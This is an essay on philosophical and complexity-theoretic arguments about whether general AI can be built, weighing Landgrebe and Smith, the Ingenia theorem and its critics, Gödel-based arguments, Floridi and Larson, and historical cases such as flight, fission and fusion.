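Landgrebe and Smith set out their argument in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defended it again in October 2026. They hold that every algorithm a computer runs implements a mathematical model, so no computer, however fast, can reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of that system. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of what they call logic systems. Complex systems, by contrast, evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed space of possible states. They count human beings and human societies as complex systems.

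The computer scientist Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, lays out the premises of the book. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can construct such a model of a complex system.
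5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

The support for the fourth premise comes mostly from the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. In symbols, where X(t) is the quantity of interest at time t and E[X] is its average over all cases:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Landgrebe and Smith give the everyday example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time, every molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so one can work out how they are all distributed from the history of a single molecule. This stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

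They borrow a second example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But someone who plays for a long time will win about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical player's wealth is therefore multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth should be about $13,000, while the median player has 52 cents. About one player in seven ends up ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

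A machine learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on a set of examples, and its designers hope that it will make few errors on new cases. The standard theory justifies that hope if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike any recorded before. If they are right, a low error rate in training would guarantee nothing about later performance, however large the training set.

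The gamble shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model, since the rule about the coin is a complete model of it. One can even recover ergodicity by tracking the logarithm of each round's growth factor, which has the same average over time as across players. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is too simple to generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then some feature of complex systems other than non-ergodicity is needed to explain why we can't model a brain.

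Having no guarantee of success is also very different from being certain to fail. When Covid-19 first appeared, doctors had no guarantee that their experience with other diseases would carry over, but a good deal of it did.

The most awkward fact for the argument is that people cope in the environments that are supposed to defeat machines. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they agree that the brain is a physical system. It is also finite and can learn only from the past. At least one finite physical system therefore copes with a non-ergodic world, so non-ergodicity alone cannot rule machines out. They could answer that the brain copes because it is itself a complex system, and that engineers cannot reproduce one. This is consistent, but the argument then depends entirely on the second and third premises, according to which engineers need a predictive model of the brain before they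 can match it. Evolution produced brains without a model of anything. People who train neural networks do not write equations for the finished network's behaviour either. They write and run a procedure that adjusts the network.

Rapaport disputes those premises too. AI researchers mostly want a system that does what people do, by whatever method, and emulating the brain would be only one way to get it. He also doubts that researchers need perfect prediction. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to have reliability that only a mathematical proof can supply, but human drivers have no such proof and crash fairly often. Human abilities also vary widely, and a machine would only have to fall within that range.

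Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith's argument covers only known mathematics. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and elsewhere that no "existing form of mathematics" can model the central nervous system. To conclude that general AI is impossible, they also need the premise that nobody will discover a suitable new kind of mathematics, and Rapaport finds no argument for it in the book. He also notes that they come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively, which would make the fourth premise true by definition but leave the first in need of proof. The specialists on complex systems whom they cite for the definition say in the same textbook that such systems are algorithmic.

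Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most that general AI is practically impossible with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. A lasting practical obstacle would still prevent people from building a general AI, but Landgrebe and Smith have not shown that future mathematics won't remove this one.

Landgrebe and Smith argue more convincingly against one popular reply, which is that a large enough neural network could be intelligent because neural networks can approximate so many functions. The reply relies on a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem only proves that a suitable network exists. Training might never find it, and the theorem assumes a fixed function, whereas the demands on a person keep changing.

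They also accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and count large language models among them. In a footnote they call these models very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. Experiments must then determine how much intellectual work partial models can do. A valid proof in number theory stays valid however much society changes, so the argument gives no reason to think that a machine could not find one. It does give a reason to expect machines to struggle with open-ended work that depends on new circumstances, such as diplomacy or running a company.

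### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) concede much more to the other side in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program would behave as people do, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They claim that nobody could find such a program by machine learning, because the search is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³.

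They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each consisting of a situation s and something b that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and her computer has room for a program of length K. They call her task AI-by-Learning. Given K and a way of sampling from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, she has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

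Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that a human might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of someone who picks behaviours at random. Dr. Ingenia has to beat that rate by only ε(n), and only with some probability δ(n). Both can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If situations take 1,000 bits and the power is 2, a margin of one in a million is enough. If one of two possible behaviours is human-like, her program would pass by being right 50.0001% of the time.

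The Ingenia theorem states that even this is intractable. Its proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given random examples, each a string of n bits labelled 0 or 1. We are promised that either a short, efficient program gets every label right, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Hirahara (2022) had proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this kind of problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for everything in the class. Most experts believe no such method exists.

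The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours.
3. Run the learning method on the examples several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect short program exists, the best program will very probably beat chance. If none exists, no program of the permitted length can beat chance by enough to notice.
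5. So the test reveals which case holds, and Perfect-vs-Chance has a fast solution. Since it has none, neither does AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a single coherent capacity such as language or perception. They say such a system will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks, and is at best a "decoy".

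### Does the theorem concern human beings?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the same proof would rule out tasks that computers can learn. He suggests replacing human behaviour with the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, so that a situation becomes a photograph and a behaviour becomes a label such as "cat". Every step of the proof still holds, so it would equally prove that no computer can learn to label ImageNet pictures, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. It would also prove that no computer can learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is an even simpler task.

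According to Guerzhoy, the mistake is that the paper uses the letter D in two senses. When the paper introduces AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of what people do in various situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. A method that solved Dr. Ingenia's original problem would only have to work on human behaviour, yet Step 2 feeds it the strings and labels of an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance instance. If we require the method to work on every distribution, as the paper's appendix does, the proof is valid. But it then shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

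Human behaviour has much structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people who write English seldom produce random strings of letters. Whether this structure makes human behaviour easy enough to learn is unknown, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. He compares the paper's argument to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that general type are NP-hard, even though many individual puzzles are easy.

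The paper describes its result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because it gives Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low pass mark. These concessions make her task easier, but requiring her method to work on any distribution makes it harder. The paper does not show that her task is, on balance, easier than learning from people.

One might try to repair the proof by pointing out, as Van Rooij has, that D is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows distributions with no known connection to people, such as behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, a formula designed to be practically impossible to reverse. A more promising argument is that human behaviour really does include some unlearnable parts, because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper,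 such as encrypting messages with a secret random key. Guerzhoy replies that nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without seeing the key, and that the task might become easy if the data included the person's working. Since other people cannot predict the encrypted text either, a machine that failed to do so would not fall short of human ability.

Van Rooij and Guest still hold the theorem's conclusion. Their 2026 article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, again calls AI systems decoys and relies on the 2024 paper for the claim. Radboud University's press release *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which is about the article, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, whatever resources companies spend. This claim is stronger than the one in the 2024 paper, which was about the next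 few decades. The release gives no new argument for it and does not answer Guerzhoy's objection, which therefore stands.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Like most results of its kind, the Ingenia theorem depends on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard. Hirahara's proof uses randomness, so a fast learning method of the kind the theorem rules out would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. The theorem therefore assumes that no such randomised method exists (NP ⊄ BPP), which almost all computer scientists believe.

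The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a more specific claim, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The Ingenia theorem still holds, because the new algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than any fixed power of n, and it is still unknown whether fast methods exist for all of NP.

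The refutation does weaken the paper's claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity will consume an astronomical amount of resources. Given the assumption, NP-hardness alone implies only that the running time grows faster than every fixed power of n. The function 2^√n does that too, and at n = 100 it equals 1,024, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Before October 2026, someone could have cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a reason to expect running times closer to 2ⁿ, but now they would need a different reason.

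A remark by Hirahara narrows the theorem further. In his hard cases, the perfect program computes a very simple rule, which adds up certain bits of the input and reports whether the total is odd or even. Gaussian elimination, a method from school algebra, quickly finds a rule of this type that fits the examples. The hard part is deciding whether some especially short program can express the rule. Writing such a rule out in full takes about n bits, one for each bit of the input. The cases behind the theorem are therefore hard only if Dr. Ingenia's program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Real AI systems are under no such restriction, and the original thought experiment lets her buy more memory. Learning an arbitrary rule is probably still hard with a larger memory, but the evidence for that comes from cryptography and concerns rules that resemble ciphers more than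 conversations.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, raises a different worry about the assumption. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. Suppose that no physical process can tractably produce such organisms unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in that much luck. The choice is less clear than he suggests, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where language users arose, however unlikely that was (an observation selection effect). But it is easier to reject the idea that producing language users is intractable, and doing so is consistent with the Ingenia theorem.

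### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Landgrebe and Smith think engineers could never obtain a model of the mind, and van Rooij and her colleagues think engineers could never find the program. Lucas (1961) and Penrose (1989, 1994) argued that no such program exists. Their argument still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) cites it among the main challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

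In 1931 Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by rules that a machine could check. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if the system does not prove it. If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

Suppose that a computer program could produce every mathematical truth that humans can know. The program is equivalent to a formal system, so there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. But we can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. We therefore know something that the program cannot produce, which contradicts the supposition. Since the same argument applies to any program, Lucas and Penrose conclude that human mathematical ability does not come from a program.

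The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that we see only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent. People are confident about this for ordinary arithmetic, but a program that matched everything mathematicians can do would be far more complicated, and nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it would ever contradict itself. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that reproduced their reasoning faithfully might be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes. But to use the theorem, they would have to know that what remained after all the corrections was consistent, and they could not know this just from being able to correct errors.

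Gödel sentences also have a human counterpart. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but few people would conclude that Lucas has a weaker mind.

Even if the argument worked, it would have little bearing on general AI as defined here. It concerns one peculiar sentence for each program, and a machine that couldn't prove its own sentence could still do nearly all the mathematics anyone wants. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be some kind of computational process that no Turing machine can match. Chalmers's reply to Penrose, that engineers could exploit the same process, would then apply.

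### What a sound proof would have to contain

A proof that general AI cannot be built would need a mathematically precise definition of the machine's task, and "behaves like a human" is not precise enough. The proof would also have to cover machines that do the same work as people without imitating them. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player with moves that no human would have chosen. A theorem about the difficulty of imitating people would not apply to such machines.

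The proof would then have to use facts about that particular task. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. No bias is better than any other on average over all conceivable tasks, but one can be much better on a specific task. Convolutional networks, for example, did much better on photographs because their design suits the structure of images. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a good bias for general AI. Proving that they never will would require showing that no bias within our reach suits the work humans do, and nobody knows how to describe that work mathematically.

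Learning from examples of human behaviour is also only one way to build a general AI. A full proof would have to rule out copying the structure of the brain, and programs that learn by trial and error or by checking their own proofs. It would need to give specific quantities, since a result about what happens as problems grow without limit could hold even if an AI succeeded at every size that matters to people. It would also have to explain why the obstacle did not stop evolution from producing brains or children from learning to talk. An argument that applied to every finite physical system would fail, because it would also rule out general intelligence in human beings, who are finite physical systems.

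These demands are heavy, and general AI could easily be unbuildable even if nobody can meet them. Perhaps the only workable designs are too intricate for people to find in any realistic time. That would be a fact about human ingenuity and budgets, and such facts can seldom be proved. Nobody proved, for example, that the Romans could not build a steam locomotive. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown that machines cannot learn human-level cognition, and he says he has not shown that they can.

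The failure of the proofs is therefore very weak evidence that general AI can be built. They were certain to fail if it can be built, but they would probably have failed even if it can't. Suppose that, if general AI can't be built, there was a 5% chance that someone would have found a sound proof by now. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so someone who was 50% confident that general AI can be built should become about 51% confident.

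## What follows from the fact that no known method produces one?

Most people who doubt that anyone will build a general AI say that nobody knows how to build one, but they have no proof that it is impossible. Luciano Floridi has argued this since 2015, and Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made a related argument in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Neither thinks the machine is logically impossible, so the failure of the supposed proofs of impossibility does not weaken their arguments.

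### Why Floridi and Larson doubt it

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, Floridi wrote, "True AI is not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible." He argued that we have no idea how to begin engineering it, partly because we understand so little about our own brains. Floridi (2022) made the same case at greater length in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*.

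Much of the answer depends on what "could" means. Someone who feels unwell and says "I could be sick tomorrow" has evidence. Someone who says that an unknown relative could just have died and left them $10 million has none, and is saying only that the story contains no contradiction. Floridi thinks that people who say a superintelligent machine could appear usually mean it only in this second sense. He would take them seriously if they could point to something in current or foreseeable computer science that made true AI even remotely plausible. This demand is reasonable, because a claim that something is a real possibility needs positive support, and for a machine the obvious support is a method that might lead to it.

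His comparison of true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe is less fair. We can rule out such a calculation because we know how many steps it needs and how fast computers run. Nobody has a comparable figure for general AI, so not knowing how to build it doesn't justify the comparison.

Floridi uses "true AI" to mean machines like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He expects ordinary computers to outperform people at more and more tasks without any intelligence. If they came to do most intellectual work that way, they would count as general AI under a definition based on performance, but Floridi could still say true AI was as far away as ever.

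Larson's argument is about three kinds of inference. If it is raining and rain wets the streets, we can deduce that the streets are wet. If the streets were wet after every shower on record, we can conclude by induction that they will be wet after the next one. Abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as when we see wet streets and guess that it rained. The guess may be wrong, since a fire hydrant might have burst, but further observation can correct it. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, gives Larson's example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' motions although the available data did not require it. Larson thinks people also rely on abduction constantly in everyday life, for instance to work out what an ambiguous remark means.

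Early AI programs used deduction, applying rules that people had written, while machine learning uses induction, finding patterns in examples. In the 1980s and 1990s some researchers tried to program abduction directly, but Larson told TechTalks (*Abductive inference*) that their systems only used deduction in another form. He concludes, in a passage Conversational Leadership reproduces, that the inferences needed for general intelligence cannot be "programmed, learned, or engineered with our current knowledge of AI".

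Together, these arguments address the objection that AI keeps improving. Floridi repeats a remark he credits to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that reaching the top of a tree is the end of the journey, not the first step towards the moon. If every known method lacks a kind of reasoning that general intelligence requires, success at chess or at reading X-rays would bring machines no closer to it, and general AI would have no more support than the $10 million inheritance.

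### Three meanings of "no known method"

People who say that no known method produces a general AI may be making any of three claims:

- No method has produced one yet.
- Nobody has a worked-out design.
- Somebody has shown that the known methods cannot produce one.

Every machine that exists today was once something nobody had managed to build, as the aeroplane was until 17 December 1903. A lack of success is some evidence of difficulty, but how much depends on how long and how hard people have tried. Some also dispute that general AI is still unbuilt, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on four researchers who argue in *Nature* that generally intelligent systems already exist.

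The lack of a design matters less than it may seem, because people often make things they could not have designed. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not explain what limits the efficiency of such engines until 1824. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years without knowing that it was alive. A method can work even if the people using it don't understand why. Floridi's point about our ignorance of the brain therefore shows that we lack a theory of intelligence, not that we lack a way to produce it. Having no design does make it harder to estimate what a project will cost or whether it will end.

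A demonstration that known methods cannot produce general AI is much stronger evidence than the fact that none has done so. The tallest trees are about 115 metres high, so we know without trying that nobody will climb one to the moon. Larson makes this kind of claim about machine learning. If he is right, researchers trying to build general AI with machine learning alone are wasting their time.

But his argument moves too quickly from how engineers make a system to what the system can do. Natural selection forms no hypotheses, yet it produced brains that do. Similarly, a training procedure that only extracts patterns from examples might produce a network that does something else. To show that it can't, Larson would need evidence about trained networks, not just the name of the procedure. He offered some evidence in an interview, FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*, where he predicted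 that a language model would not grasp the difference between a man riding a horse and a horse riding a man. Anyone can test this prediction on each new model.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models do not perform abduction, even though they do well on some tests of it. The models often come close to human level on a benchmark that asks which of two hypotheses best explains a short story, and in another study GPT-4 gave reasonable explanations of medical symptoms and crime-scene clues. Floridi and colleagues attribute these results to training text full of human explanations, which the models imitate. When nothing in that text fits, the models may invent a disease or a reference. They may also fail when someone changes a familiar puzzle in an unfamiliar way, which people can adapt to.

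A failure of that kind would matter under any definition of general AI, but whether a system reaches a correct explanation by real abduction matters only if general AI must reason as people do. A system that reliably found the right diagnosis would be doing a diagnostician's intellectual work, whatever the process was called.

Larson and Floridi also disagree about what is missing. Larson thinks machines cannot come up with hypotheses. Floridi and colleagues recommend language models as a source of hypotheses, but say the models lack a way to check them. Engineers can partly fill that gap by connecting a model to a search engine, a calculator or a laboratory. Floridi and colleagues reply that needing such additions proves their point, and it does for language models on their own. But a general AI can have as many parts as its builders like, and Floridi and colleagues explicitly take no position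 on future systems.

Larson, too, thinks general AI can be built. He told FARSIGHT that people should manage it eventually, because nature has already produced general intelligence. He expects it to take a scientific breakthrough that nobody can foresee.

People often add that general AI must therefore be far away. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander argues that this does not follow, even if language models are a dead end. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, according to which something that has lasted T years so far has an even chance of lasting at least another T. In its usual form, the rule gives the probability that the wait ends within t more years as

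t / (t + T)

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so T is 9. The chance of another advance as important is then 1/4 within three years and 1/2 within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so for an advance as important as that, T is 16 and the chance reaches 1/4 after a little over five years.

These figures help correct the idea that "needs a breakthrough" means "not in our lifetimes", but they err on the high side. They give the chance of some advance of the right size, and the next one might not be what general AI needs. If there were only an even chance that it was, the 1/4 would become 1/8. Alexander's list of past landmarks also includes only ideas that worked. But he doesn't need exact numbers to conclude that we can rule out the methods we have and still know little about how soon somebody will find another.

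### Flight and the chain reaction

Floridi recalls a colleague who argued that we should take superintelligent machines seriously because people once wrongly thought flying was impossible. Floridi replied that by the same reasoning we should take immortality seriously. He is right that no list of surprising inventions can show that general AI can be built. But we can still use history to test whether the lack of a known method for building a machine is a good sign that no one will build it.

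Some people dismissed the aeroplane before it was invented. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* credits Lord Kelvin with declaring in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible. It also quotes a 1903 *New York Times* editorial which estimated that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build one. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks after the editorial appeared.

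In a 1908 speech reprinted by Aviation Quotations, Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. But in May 1900 he had written that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", in a letter quoted in Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*. In 1901 he doubted only the date, after a discouraging summer in which the brothers' new glider produced far less lift than the published tables predicted.

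In September 1901, Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that people could already make adequate wings and light enough engines, and that the main unsolved problem was how to balance and steer (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, 1901). Gliders had been carrying people for a decade. Wright and his brother built a wind tunnel, corrected the figures for lift and learned to control a glider in 1902. Their longest flight in December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905, according to American Heritage, they could stay up for half an hour.

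Unlike the airplane, which followed working gliders, nuclear power had no partly working forerunner. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He had good reason to say so, because physicists transformed atoms by firing particles at them, nearly all the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

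Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a way around the problem. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, each of those could hit another nucleus, and after 80 rounds of doubling there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, although he knew of no element that behaved this way, and none of the ones he tested did. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Even then Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely, but on 2 December 1942 he and his team started the first reactor, under the stands of a Chicago sports ground.

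Rutherford correctly showed that the known method wasted energy. His mistake was to conclude from this that every method would fail. Larson could likewise be right about machine learning as it was in 2021, and we would still have learned little about whether general AI is possible.

### Machines that did not arrive

Unlike the aeroplane, some machines that people hoped for were never built. Inventors had been proposing perpetual motion machines since at least the twelfth century. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining them, some 70 years before physicists established the conservation of energy. The Academy based its decision on what was then known of mechanics and on a long record of failure, and it was right. This is the best precedent for sceptics of general AI, since it shows that people can reasonably give up on a machine before they know the law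 that forbids it.

Molecular assemblers, microscopic machines that would build objects one molecule at a time, are a harder case. *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said in 1959 that as far as he could see, physics did not rule out "maneuvering things atom by atom". In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler proposed assemblers that could also copy themselves. He pointed to a natural example, the ribosome, which builds proteins in every living cell by following genetic instructions.

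The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied in 2001 that the assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they handled and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers and would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions. Smalley then argued, in a published 2003 exchange, that controlling a reaction takes something like an enzyme. Enzymes need water, and most of the materials Drexler wanted to make cannot be made in water.

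Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* reports that Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to find out whether molecular manufacturing was "a real possibility or not". The US National Research Council examined the question in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems would eventually be able to do. Nobody has built Drexler's molecular assembler since, but hardly anyone has had the money to try, so its absence is weak evidence that it can't be built.

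Fusion power is different again. It has had plenty of money and several known methods, but no power station runs on it yet. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a fuel pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

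### What separated the successes from the failures

| Machine | Natural example known at the time | Law of nature against it | Partial success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane (in 1901) | Birds | None | Gliders that carried people | Flew in 1903 |
| Nuclear chain reaction (in 1933) | None | None | None | Reactor in 1942 |
| Perpetual motion machine | None | Conservation of energy | None | Impossible |
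| Molecular assembler | Ribosomes, which make only proteins | Disputed | Devices that move single atoms | Not built |
| Fusion power station | The Sun | None | More energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in | Not built |

Of the things in the table, only a law of nature that rules out the machine settles whether it is possible. A natural example is reassuring but not necessary. Szilard knew of no natural chain reaction, although uranium deposits in Gabon were later found to have sustained one about two billion years ago. A natural example also doesn't always help engineers much. The Sun holds its fuel together by its own gravity, which no power station can do, and its core produces only about as much heat per cubic metre as a compost heap, so a fusion power station has to work quite differently. The ribosome may be a poor guide to assemblers for a similar reason.

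Even knowing a method is a poor guide to how soon a technology will be built. For 70 years, physicists have known in outline how to build a fusion reactor, and there is still no fusion power station. Yet nine years before physicists produced a nuclear chain reaction, nobody could name a suitable element.

Five famous cases cannot give a success rate, but they suggest which comparisons are apt. Perpetual motion is a bad comparison, because general AI has a natural example in the brain and no known law of physics rules it out. Fusion power and assemblers are better comparisons for a sceptic, because they show that a machine can be physically possible and still remain unbuilt for decades, perhaps for ever.

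The sceptic and the optimist would still disagree about whether AI has had any partial success. The Wrights could measure theirs in seconds of flight, because they wanted to stay in the air longer. A rising chess score is more like height in a tree, since a program can play perfect chess and do nothing else. For general AI, the equivalent measure is the range of intellectual work a single system can do well. Growth in that range would be real partial success, and Dreyfus's remark would not apply to it. It could still level off, as Floridi warns with a joke from *The Economist*. The joke projects that turkeys, which more than doubled in weight between 1929 and 2014, would be as big as people in 150 years if they kept growing at that rate.

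### Can insiders tell when a breakthrough is near?

In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used the stories of Wright and Fermi to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough often cannot see it coming. Someone who does not know how to build a thing tends to say it is 50 years away. According to Yudkowsky, it feels about that distant whether it is really 50 years away or two. If so, the feeling is about equally likely in either case, and by Bayes's rule it is not evidence for either.

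Yudkowsky gives two reasons why AI researchers might be too pessimistic. First, a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. In late 1942, physicists outside the Manhattan Project could easily have thought that a reactor was decades away. Second, researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

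He once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had just agreed that general AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" refers to the trophy. At the time, the best programs scored between 50 and 60%.

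Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's long timelines weren't based on any real model of future progress. The Winograd forecast was still narrowly correct, because programs did not pass 80% until 2019, some months after the two years had ended.

The essay's title refers to fire alarms because of a 1968 experiment in which students filled in forms while smoke seeped into the room. Three-quarters of those alone reported it, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, and Yudkowsky thinks there will never be an equivalent for general AI. Whatever a machine achieves, somebody will be able to say the task was easier than it looked, as many did when a computer won at chess.

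He overstates how blind insiders are. By the autumn of 1942 Fermi had measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles of uranium and graphite, and knew that a large enough pile would work. He could tell because, in theory, the reaction would sustain itself once each neutron led, on average, to at least one more. AI researchers have no agreed measure with a known threshold, which is a better reason than Fermi's early doubts to think they might be taken by surprise.

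Insiders can also be too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in the 1960s that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Bhabha was just as wrong about fusion. If experts both overestimate and underestimate how far off a technology is, neither their doubts nor their enthusiasm should count for much.

A more serious objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that he chose his examples from machines that were eventually built. Suppose that experts can see no way to build any of 100 machines, and that people build five of them within 20 years. Historians will later find an embarrassing quotation about each of the five, and the doubters will look foolish even though they were right about the other 95. We need to know how many of the doubted machines were built. It is easier to find out how many of the successful machines had doubters, but that tells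 us very little.

Nobody has compiled a full list of machines that experts once saw no way to build, and most of the failures have probably left no record. But suppose there were 100 such machines, and 5 were built within 20 years. Someone who knew only that experts had no method should have given each machine a 5% chance of arriving in that time. That is a good reason not to expect any particular one soon, but the chance is far too high to call it impossible. The figure also doesn't show how many of the other 95 could have been built, since some may have needed only another ten years or a larger budget.

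## How can one put a number on a machine that has never existed?

Nobody has counted the machines that experts once saw no way to build, so the figure of 5 in 100 was only an illustration. We have the same shortage of data when we estimate the probability that people can build a general AI, and some philosophers conclude that we should not give a number at all in such cases.

### Possibilities or probabilities?

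Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists mistakes people make when planning for futures they cannot predict. One, which he calls the guru fallacy, is to treat the strength of experts' beliefs as a probability without evidence that the experts can judge that particular question. On an unusual question, he writes, "even our best experts might have no clue".

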